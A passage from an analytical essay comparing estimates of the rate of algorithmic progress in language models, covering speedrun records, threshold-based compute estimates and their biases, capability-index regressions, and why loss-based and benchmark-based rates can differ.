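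Over 22 months, that is about 6.5-fold a year, as fast as some of the benchmark-based estimates. But most of the early records came from adding techniques that researchers elsewhere already used. METR attributes 6.7-fold of the speed-up to ideas contestants imported directly, 3.0-fold to ideas they adapted and only 1.6-fold to ideas they invented. The starting recipe was closer to those of 2019 than to those of 2024, so the contestants made several years' worth of progress in a few months.

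Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year in FLOP. METR notes that Parker Whitfill's separate analysis gives a similar rate. Gundlach's rate is also close to the 1.58-fold a year implied at a fixed 10^18 FLOP by the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the study and the speedrun cover different periods. For the years they share, 2019 to 2023, the study's experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77-fold. Gundlach suggests that some speedrun tricks don't work in larger models, that contestants have tuned their recipes to the competition, and that the experiments probably missed some innovations.

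The speedrun shows little sign that gains grow with scale. Contestants' improvements helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters about as much as one with 124 million or, if anything, slightly less. This doesn't contradict the LSTM result, since every model in the competition is a Transformer and Gundlach and colleagues found nearly parallel curves for Transformers. Some of the ideas have also proved useful at much larger scales. Developers now use the Muon optimizer, which a contestant invented for the speedrun, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

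The latest records are harder to interpret. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, October 2026) describes a sixfold gain from one idea, cutting the time from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model retrieved hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens. The same hints may help a large model far less, because it can learn common sequences itself. Fixing the data and the loss target removes two sources of confusion, but it also rewards methods that help only at that target.

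### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, who works at a leading developer with access to evidence that outsiders lack, guesses that progress is about fourfold a year. In the 2025 passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes, he writes that companies regularly find "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold. He starts from the 1.68-fold a year that the 2020 image-recognition study found, says the pace has probably increased, and adds that the older figure leaves out "efficiency and hardware".

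Byrnes finds a fourfold efficiency gain per year implausible as a long-run rate, because it would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years of work on Transformers. Byrnes estimates that better learning algorithms have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018, excluding the Transformer itself and Chinchilla rebalancing, and suspects that double counting explains the difference. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their theoretical speed until it buys more chips and communication between them becomes a bottleneck, which cuts utilisation to 40%. If engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider comparing the two training runs would see unchanged utilisation and more compute. Multiplying the company's gain by the growth in its compute would count the same improvement twice.

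Published utilisation figures fit this account. A reader of the essay lists 30% for a 2019 system, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024. Despite a great deal of engineering work in those years, the share of the chips' speed that large runs achieved rose less than twofold. Multiplying separately measured gains could also overstate the total, as it did in the ablation experiments.

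Other readers replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, not the average over seven years, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, changed some of the wording in response. The objection also rests on a guess about what Amodei included, though his mention of hardware suggests that the fourfold figure is closer to a fall in cost than to a fall in FLOP. Byrnes cites an estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year. If Amodei's figure includes that improvement, all other improvements together account for about 3.1-fold a year.

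## Estimates from benchmark scores

The perplexity records end in 2023 and leave out post-training. Benchmark scores cover the years since then and reflect everything a developer did to a model before releasing it. Some researchers choose a score and track the least training compute any model has needed to reach it. Others fit an equation to the scores of many models and calculate the rate of progress from the equation's fitted constants.

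### The cheapest model at each score

Scher used the first approach in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published in December 2025. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the scores come from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks.

For a threshold of 20 points, the first model to qualify is OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and scored 21.5. Scher went through the later models in order of release and kept each one that reached 20 with less training compute than any before it. Of the 51 models that reached 20, eight set a record. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of their compute falls by 0.93 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 8.6.

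Scher repeated this for every fifth point on the scale. The last column shows how much the rate changes when Scher leaves out one record-setting model at a time and recalculates the record.

| Score reached | Record-setting models | First to last record | Yearly factor | Range with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16 | 9–22 |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70 | 1.2–10 million |
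| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11 | 8–13 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 8.6 | 8–33 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210 | 50–320 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17 | 14–26 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26 | 21–9,500 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 17 | 9–17,000 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000 | 3,300–210,000 |

Thresholds of 50, 55 and 60 give yearly factors of 2, 11 and 6. Each factor is based on two models released less than two months apart, so Scher gives them no weight in the mean.

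The median across all twelve thresholds is 16. The figure of 60 is rounded up from a weighted mean of 57, for which Scher chose the weights by judgement. Scher averages the logarithms of the factors because a plain average would be about 3,600. Most of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from two rows of the table, the thresholds of 45 and 25. The weighted mean falls to about 25 without the first and to about 17 without both.

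The results also depend on which compute estimates are included. These results use only the models whose compute Epoch AI labels "Confident" or "Likely". With only the "Confident" models, the median is 13 and the weighted mean is 47. With every available estimate, the median is 70 and the weighted mean is 55.

### Why the record-setters exaggerate progress

Outsiders' estimates of training compute can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and choosing the model with the lowest estimated compute at each score favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Suppose that ten equally efficient models come out over a year, each trained with 10^24 FLOP, and that a typical error is a factor of two in either direction. The first estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the lowest of the ten will average about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Measured progress will therefore be almost threefold in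 a year when there was none. Overestimates don't cancel this out, because a high estimate is ignored unless it belongs to the first model to reach the score.

This happened in early versions of Scher's analysis, which gave rates of around 200 a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models, including Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. Scher checked the most influential models by hand and corrected some of their figures.

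Even with perfect compute figures, the record for least compute would fall as more models came out, because some models are much more efficient than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, among major developers, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for developer and release date. If that spread is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the best of ten models needs about 1/9 as much compute as a typical one, and the best of 100 needs about 1/38 as much. This fall should count in an estimate of the least compute needed to reproduce a capability, since the efficient models exist, but it doesn't mean that the typical training recipe improved.

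The start of each record has the opposite problem, because the first developer to reach a score has often used a lot of compute to get there. At the threshold of 45, the record begins with xAI's Grok 3 on 17 February 2025. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released about a week later, passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher points out that nobody made an order of magnitude of algorithmic progress that week, but the difference still counts as progress in the fitted line. Ho and colleagues (2025) give another example. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If compute fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

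The records for the lowest thresholds also start too late. GPT-4 is the first model in the records for 5, 10, 15 and 20 points because the data is missing weaker models from before March 2023 that were trained with less compute. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, scored 8.3 but has no compute estimate.

At every threshold except 10, the rate in Scher's leave-one-out test stays at about 8× a year or higher whichever model is removed, so no single outlier explains the fast rates. But the test can't detect a bias that affects every record-setter. When Scher removes the model with the lowest compute estimate, the model with the next lowest takes its place, and its estimate is also more likely than most to be too low.

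### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, first argued that two models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, drove Scher's result. Shah said both were widely seen as cases where the developer used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient training. Catching up with them would then be easier than catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. He suggested reporting the rates for the two groups separately.

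Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16 and the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44. Scher also noted that the rates are 17 to 26 at thresholds of 30, 35 and 40, whose records include neither model. Shah withdrew the claim, but thought the fall in the mean was large given that Grok 3 alone probably caused it, and preferred the median.

Shah's other main objection was the spread of the results. Among the models with "Confident" compute estimates, the rates run from 1.15× to 19,400× a year. With every estimate included, one threshold gives 2.65 × 10^16× a year. Shah saw this as a sign that the method depends on choices that should hardly matter. Scher agreed that the exact number is unreliable, which is why Scher's overall judgement was 20× a year, with a range of 2× to 200×. But Scher replied that even most of the lower results were above the 3× a year Scher had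 previously believed.

Shah still expected the method to overstate catch-up progress, partly because developers may tune later models for benchmarks and partly because reasoning models use more compute when they answer. But Shah agreed that threefold a year is too low for catch-up progress, so the remaining disagreement was much smaller than the first objection suggests.

### Two forecasts and a changing index

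Scher and Shah each forecast the least training compute that would reach a score of 65 by 29 September 2026. Their baseline was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an openly released Chinese model from a year earlier. They put its score at 65.9 and its training compute at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Scher's central forecast was 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24. Shah's was 3 × 10^23, a fall of about 13-fold, with an interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Either fall would have been much more than threefold progress, which would have lowered the figure only to about 1.3 × 10^24.

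Nobody can settle the forecasts as written, because the index changed. Artificial Analysis replaced version 3.0 in January 2026 and dropped three of its benchmarks. The highest score fell from 73 to 50, according to the AI news site The Decoder. After further changes, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the science test GPQA Diamond on 4 September because models had saturated it. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, even for the same model. The last column of this table follows Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that Alibaba released in April 2026.

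| Version | In use | Highest score | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | September–December 2025 | 73 | not yet released |
| 4.0 | January–June 2026 | 50 at launch | 43.5 |
| 4.1.1 | August–September 2026 | 66 | 32 |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | 53 | 19 |

The score of 66 is for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 3 September, the day before the next revision, the programmer Simon Willison quoted a score of 61 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and linked to the source (Willison 2026). Artificial Analysis gave both models 53 on version 4.3, so no model on the current scale had reached 65 by the deadline. The Qwen scores of 32 and 19 come from Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.6 35B A3B vs MiMo-V2-Flash* and *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 vs Qwen3.6 35B A3B*.

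Two listings from April 2026 repeat scores from version 4.0, which allows a rough check. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* (2026) lists the baseline model at 32.9 points, and its *Qwen* (2026) lists Qwen3.6-35B-A3B at 43.5. The Qwen model uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so each trillion training tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did the earlier Qwen3 models, the total would be about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about a sixth of the baseline's compute after roughly seven months, which is within both forecasters' intervals. This is weak evidence, because the training set size is a guess and the figure omits post-training, but it fits fast catch-up progress better than threefold progress a year.

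A threshold method needs a scale that stays the same when the tests change. Epoch AI's capability index tries to provide one by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Its *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* entry lists the baseline model at 144 points on that index. The model ranked 10th of 142 models at release and later 100th of 242.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

The method behind Epoch AI's index comes from the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, who fitted it to 1,324 scores of 179 models. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on one number for the model and two for the benchmark:

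score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The team fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

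On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The equation predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, so this easy benchmark hardly separates them. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 3, the predictions would be about 6% and 61%. Many models have scores on both easy and hard benchmarks, so the fit can place all the models on one scale, even those with no benchmark in common.

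The team then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The constant k is how much capability increases with compute when the recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, the team compared models of different sizes within a family, since those models share a recipe. The average across three generations of Meta's Llama models was k = 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. The team then used this value of k to calculate b for every model. They found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, excluding those they classed as distilled.

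To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to raise ln(compute) by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The yearly factor is therefore exp(1.77), or about 5.9, which the paper rounds to 6.

### How much depends on k

The rate is very sensitive to k because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family gives k = 0.18 and a rate of 5 a year. Llama 2 gives 0.20 and 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better recipes have to explain more of the improvement, and each unit of improvement is also worth more compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

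The central estimate of k rests on twelve models, four from each of three families. The team put a threshold method like Scher's in an appendix because of a shortage of data, but Scher considers the shortage here worse. However, the recipe stays almost the same within a family as compute rises, so better recipes can't explain the slope, as they could in a larger sample.

The team also tried other methods on the same capability scores:

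| Method | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1–50 |
| k from Llama families, models with the best recipes | 9 | 3–40 |
| k from all models at once, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1–6.5 |
| k from all models at once, models with the best recipes | 3.5 | 2.6–4.8 |
| One regression on compute and release date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Direct observation | 10 | 2–400 |

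Estimating k from all models at once ignores their release dates. Later models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so this method attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute, which raises k to 0.22 and lowers the estimated rate. The regression in the fifth row includes the release date, and its published results imply a k of about 0.12, close to the Llama 3.1 value. But the effects of compute and release date are as hard to separate here as in the perplexity records, and the team does not treat the estimate of 20 as more reliable than the estimate of 6.

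Direct observation is similar to Scher's method. The team took models within a narrow range of capability and tracked the ones that set records for low compute. Ten overlapping ranges gave yearly factors of 2, 2, 3, 5, 10, 10, 20, 40, 300 and 400. The two highest factors come from ranges that mostly overlap, so they are probably not independent. The median of 10 is not far from Scher's 16, although the team used a different capability scale and set of models.

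### Faster growth since 2024

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change in the rate of progress. The capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year on average, but a line with one bend, in April 2024, fits better. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before the bend and 0.69 after it, which is 1.95 times as fast. This is just short of the doubling that the team had set as its criterion for an acceleration. Their method also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so the bend alone is modest evidence. METR's time horizons show a similar change in 2024, when their doubling time may have fallen from 7 months to 4.

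A change of this size would matter a great deal for algorithmic progress. The relation between capability and compute can be rearranged to give:

yearly factor = exp(yearly capability growth / k) / yearly growth in compute

If the training compute of leading models grew 4.5-fold a year throughout and k = 0.168, capability growth of 0.55 a year implies algorithmic progress of 5.9-fold a year, as in the central estimate. Capability growth of 0.35 implies 1.8-fold progress, and growth of 0.69 implies 13-fold. Most of the difference between the slow and fast estimates could therefore come from capability growth rates that differ by less than a factor of two.

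This calculation attributes the whole acceleration to better recipes. However, the models that set new capability records after October 2024 were all reasoning models, and the compute figures don't include the extra compute these models use to answer. The estimated start of the acceleration, April 2024, is several months before the first of these models, so they can't explain all of it. But that estimate is based on only a few dozen models and could easily be wrong by several months.

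### Time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues got a much lower rate from almost the same equation. They assume that a model's time horizon is a power of its effective compute, so that:

ln(horizon) = constant + γ × (ln(compute) + ln(gain))

The gain is the compute-equivalent gain over an older recipe, and γ has the same role as k. Rearranging the equation gives the growth rate of the gain:

growth of gain = (growth of horizon / γ) − growth of compute

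All three growth rates are yearly changes in natural logarithms. The team estimated γ from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. Because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, they adjusted each model's compute figure to the least compute that would have reached the same loss with the best balance of model size and data.

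The estimated γ is about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The gain then grows by a factor of 3.5 a year (a natural-log rate of 1.265), with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37. The estimate includes post-training because the horizons are those of finished models, but it assumes that two model families represent the whole field.

Converting γ to the capability scale helps explain why the studies disagree. Ho and colleagues found that one unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, or e^3.69, so dividing γ by 3.69 gives a k of 0.12, which matches the value they got from Llama 3.1. Both teams therefore agree on how much compute helps, but one gets 20 a year from that slope and the other 3.5.

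The difference comes from the growth of performance. Whitfill and colleagues used models from 2019 to 2025, when time horizons doubled about every 7 months, equivalent to 0.32 units of capability a year. Ho and colleagues measured 0.55 from 2023 on. If horizons had doubled every 4 months and nothing else had changed, Whitfill and colleagues' equation would give about 25-fold progress a year. The conversion between the two scales is approximate, and the close agreement on k may be partly luck. Still, the choice of years seems to matter far more here than the choice between a capability index and a time horizon.

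### Average progress on MMLU-Pro

Mertens and colleagues also reached a low figure, but over a shorter and more recent period. They fitted a regression to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use to answer. The outcome variable is the log-odds of the score, ln(y/(1 − y)), where y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing. The regression separates the effects of training compute, release period and developer.

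Ten times the compute raises a model's benchmark log-odds by 0.79. With compute and developer held fixed, models from the last period score 0.69 higher on this scale than those from the first. The gain shared across developers is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. This is an average across the field, so a single model trained with very little compute has little influence on it.

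The figure of about 3.5 a year assumes that this gain was spread evenly over time, which the regression doesn't support. The regression divides the models into three periods, and the second, from late 2023 to mid-2024, already shows a gain of 7.8. It shows no further shared progress between the second and third periods, although the errors are large enough to allow some.

The total also depends on the sample. Applying the same formula to the team's regressions for major developers gives a total gain of 2.2 for all 122 of their models, 1.7 for the half trained with less compute and 51 for the half trained with more. The gain may be greater at large scale, but the estimated benefit from extra compute is also much smaller for the larger models, at 0.47 per tenfold increase, and a smaller slope produces a larger gain, just as a smaller k does for Ho and colleagues. The team ran a similar analysis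 on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, and found a total gain of 11, or about 4.5 a year.

In the same data, the least compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from about 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The team attributes roughly half of the reduction to shared progress and half to the difference between the two developers. Minitron is also a distilled model. Someone who compared only these two models would attribute the whole reduction to the passage of time.

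### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Epoch AI published a simpler comparison of GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from August 2025. OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI converted the difference in scores into compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. It estimated progress of 2- to 5-fold a year.

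Over about five years, that range compounds to between 40- and 4,000-fold, so the comparison is less precise than the yearly figures suggest. But it is less sensitive than threshold methods to an error in one compute estimate, because Epoch AI compared two models with equal compute over a long interval. An error of a factor of two changes a yearly rate measured over five years by about 15%, but it doubles one measured over one year and quadruples one measured over six months.

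Like the study of time horizons, this comparison includes several years before 2024, so it could give a low rate even if progress has since become much faster. It also can't show how typical gpt-oss-20b is, because Epoch AI chose one model and one benchmark, and the model's developer could have put unusual effort into exams of this kind.

### What the slower estimates imply

Benchmark scores do not seem to inflate estimates of progress by themselves, because these studies do not all find high rates. The results differ widely even on one benchmark, as the gap between average and cheapest models on MMLU-Pro shows. The capability scores of Ho and colleagues give rates from 2.7 to 20 a year, depending mainly on how the team estimates the benefit of compute.

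Loss-based estimates have some of the same problems, since Ho and colleagues also divide by a small and uncertain slope in their perplexity study. Their threefold rate and Scher's 60 differ in metric, years, treatment of post-training, and whether they describe average or cheapest models. To isolate the effect of the metric, researchers would have to apply the same method to both the losses and the benchmark scores of one set of models. None of the benchmark studies here did that.

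## When loss and benchmark thresholds should agree, and when they should not

Estimates of algorithmic progress compare amounts of compute, not benchmark scores. A family of models may score close to zero on a test through several tenfold increases in compute and then improve quickly, so a slightly better recipe can lift a score from 1% to 50%. A jump like this does not inflate the estimate of progress, because a sharp threshold by itself does not change the amounts of compute being compared.

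### Why sharp thresholds don't change the rate

Suppose that a model's score depends only on its loss, that a lower loss always gives a higher score, and that this relation is the same for every recipe. Write it as score = g(loss). For any score s that models can reach, there is then exactly one matching loss ℓ, with g(ℓ) = s, and the rest follows in three steps:

1. A model scores at least s if, and only if, its loss is ℓ or lower.
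2. The least compute a recipe needs to score s is therefore the least compute it needs to reach the loss ℓ.
3. This holds for the old recipe and the new one, so the ratio between their compute requirements is the same at the score s as at the loss ℓ.

That ratio is the compute-equivalent gain. Annualizing it over the same number of years gives the same yearly factor, however steep g is.

For example, suppose an old recipe trained with C FLOP has a reducible loss (the part above the irreducible loss) of (C/10^22)^−0.1, and a score of 50% requires a reducible loss of 0.8. The old recipe then needs 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP to score 50%, and a recipe three times as efficient needs 3.1 × 10^22. With 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, the old recipe has a reducible loss of about 0.89. If the score is σ(k × (0.8 − reducible loss)), the old recipe scores 1% on a test with a very steep curve (k = 50) and 39% on a test with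 a gentle one (k = 5). The new recipe therefore leads by 49 points on the first test and 11 on the second, although on both tests it needs a third as much compute as the old recipe to score 50%.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the same reasoning to help developers choose between model designs. They argue that, with the training data fixed, a design that reaches every loss with less compute also reaches every capability with less compute. Their version doesn't require scores to rise steadily as loss falls. If scores dip, the new recipe's whole curve still lies further left by the same factor, but it may cross the threshold more than once, and a researcher has to decide which crossing to count.

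### When the relation between loss and score changes

The argument fails if the new recipe changes g. Suppose the recipe is three times as efficient and also uses better data or post-training, so that a reducible loss of 0.9 is now enough for a score of 50%.

| Recipe | Reducible loss needed for 50% | Compute needed (FLOP) | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.8 | 9.3 × 10^22 | – |
| Three times as efficient | 0.8 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 3 |
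| Three times as efficient, with better data or post-training | 0.9 | 0.96 × 10^22 | 9.7 |

A benchmark study would measure a 9.7-fold gain, while a loss study would measure only a 3-fold gain. The remaining factor of 3.2 comes from a modest rise in the loss required. If the irreducible loss is 1.9, the value Gundlach and colleagues used, the total loss required rises from 2.7 to 2.8, or less than 4%.

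Such a small change matters so much because the loss curve is flat. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only 21%, so a recipe that can stop slightly earlier on the curve saves a great deal of compute. More generally, if a is the exponent:

benchmark gain = loss gain × (new loss required / old loss required)^(1/a)

Both losses in this formula are reducible losses. When a is 0.1, the formula raises their ratio to the tenth power. A value of a near 0.1 is realistic, since Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for modern Transformers.

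The formula also gives the size of the shift that would explain the gap. If the loss-based rate is 3 a year, the reducible loss needed for a fixed score must rise by 7% a year to give a benchmark-based rate of 6, by 18% to give 16, and by 35% to give 60. A 7% rise seems easy to achieve, but 35% would be hard to achieve every year. With an exponent of 0.2, a rate of 60 would require an 82% rise each year.

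The relation can also shift the other way. If the new recipe needed a reducible loss of 0.75 to score 50%, the benchmark gain would be only 1.6, while the loss gain would still be 3. A benchmark study can therefore find slower progress than a loss study of the same recipes.

Loss and benchmark studies can also disagree when g is fixed but the gain depends on scale, as it does for LSTMs and Transformers. The two methods still agree when the score and loss thresholds match, but a study of easy loss targets and a study of hard benchmark scores would measure the gain at different scales.

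### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Researchers then disagreed about whether the jumps in performance between smaller and larger models were real.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of scoring rule creates most of the jumps in benchmark scores. If a model gets each token right with independent probability p, it gets all n tokens of an answer right with probability p^n. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the share of five-token answers that are entirely right rises from 3% to 59%, while the average number of wrong tokens falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 0.5.

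"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring method, using arithmetic questions and four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. Counting the errors in each answer, instead of marking it right or wrong, turned the jumps into smooth improvements. With the strict marking but many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities previously reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

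If this explanation is right, emergence can't make benchmark-based rates too high. In the simple model, p is e^(−loss), where the loss is the average over the answer's tokens, so p^n always falls as that loss rises. A score of 50% on five-token answers always corresponds to a loss of 0.139, so either threshold gives the same compute.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found evidence that some jumps in benchmark scores are real. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture, and tested them on 12 tasks in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss scored about the same, regardless of size or number of training tokens. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exams and two of math word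 problems), models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold on the exams remained when the team also tried scoring rules based on probabilities.

A real threshold of this kind doesn't break the invariance argument either, as long as researchers choose a score above chance. On the flat part of the curve, many losses correspond to the same score, so the score can't be used to infer compute. Once scores start to rise, each score again corresponds to one loss. The jumps therefore don't explain the gap, whichever group is right about their cause.

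### Scores near chance and near the ceiling

Threshold effects matter when scores contain errors. Suppose a test has 500 questions with four options each, and ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a score by 0.79, as Mertens and colleagues found for MMLU-Pro. A model with a true score of 50%, after correction for guessing, will typically score between 47% and 53%, which corresponds to a twofold difference in compute. A model with a true score of 5% will typically score between 2.3% and 7.7%, which corresponds to a 40-fold difference in compute. For a true score of 95%, the difference in compute is about fourfold.

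Errors like these can make an estimated rate of progress too high or too low. They push it upward when the estimate is based on the least compute used to reach a given score, because lucky scores and underestimated compute figures are more likely to set the record. Mistakes in a test's answer key may also make scores level off below 100%. Ho and colleagues (2025) suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models still score on the flat part of the curve.

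This noise can completely hide small improvements in loss. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compares two optimizers on a model with 130 million parameters. The final losses differ by 0.017, but the average scores on seven tasks differ by only 0.3 points, and each optimizer scores higher on some tasks. If the reducible loss is about 1 (a rough guess), the difference in loss corresponds to about 18% of the training compute. An improvement of that size can't be reliably detected with a few tasks on which small models score near chance.

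Multiple-choice tests have an additional source of scatter. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between models' results and their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they used the log probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they used that answer's probability relative to the other options, and fell further when they marked answers right or wrong.

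Information is lost because whether a model gets a question right also depends on how it spreads probability among the wrong options. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 gets the question right if it gives each of three wrong options 0.2, but wrong if it gives one of them 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions. But Du and colleagues found that average scores lay close to a single curve on most tasks, so the problem may be milder for whole tests than for single questions.

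Giving models hints avoids some of the trouble with benchmark scores near zero. Even models that fail every question on the original test improve smoothly as they get more help, which gives researchers a trend to extrapolate. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a median error of 4.3 percentage points in forecasting the largest model's score without hints, compared with 21 for a standard forecast based on compute alone. Researchers could use the same approach to compare old and new recipes at amounts of compute where both now score zero.

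### How training data changes the relation

Du and colleagues kept the training corpus fixed, so they couldn't test whether different data would change the relation between loss and scores. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line*, using more than 6,000 checkpoints (saved versions of models from different points in training). They extended *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024), a method for predicting the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, to many architectures and training setups. They measured task performance by the loss on the correct answer to each question, not by the share of questions a model gets right.

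They found that changing the training data shifts the curve of task loss against ordinary loss substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer usually shifts it little, and model size, context length and optimizer settings have almost no effect. For example, they trained a Llama model with 417 million parameters separately on three datasets and compared the versions after about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, C4 of general web text and the Pile of text from many kinds of source. The last column is recalculated here without MMLU.

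| Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on five text datasets | Average task loss | Task loss without MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 | 3.58 | 4.04 | 4.49 |
| C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 4.65 |
| The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.74 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 versions have the same average loss on ordinary text, but the FineWeb-Edu version has a much lower task loss. The Pile version has the lowest average loss on text but does worse on tasks than the FineWeb-Edu version. Replacing Llama with Mamba, a very different architecture, barely changes the Pile result, with the average loss on text still at 3.41 and the task loss at 4.70.

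FineWeb-Edu's advantage over C4 is less general than the averages suggest. More than 80% of it comes from MMLU, which consists of exam questions. Without MMLU, the average lead shrinks from 0.74 to 0.16, and the model trained on C4 does better on two of the four remaining tasks. The MMLU figure also seems unstable, since a slightly smaller Llama trained on FineWeb-Edu has an MMLU loss of 3.52 instead of 2.24.

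The choice of test text matters as well. If a study measured loss on the Pile, switching the training data from the Pile to FineWeb-Edu would look like a large step backwards, since the loss rises from 2.75 to 3.89, but if it measured loss on FineWeb-Edu, the switch would look like a large improvement. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) gives an example in which the choice reverses a comparison on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. When models have the same loss on C4 text, those trained on RedPajama do better than those trained on C4, but when they have the same loss on computer code, those trained on C4 do better.

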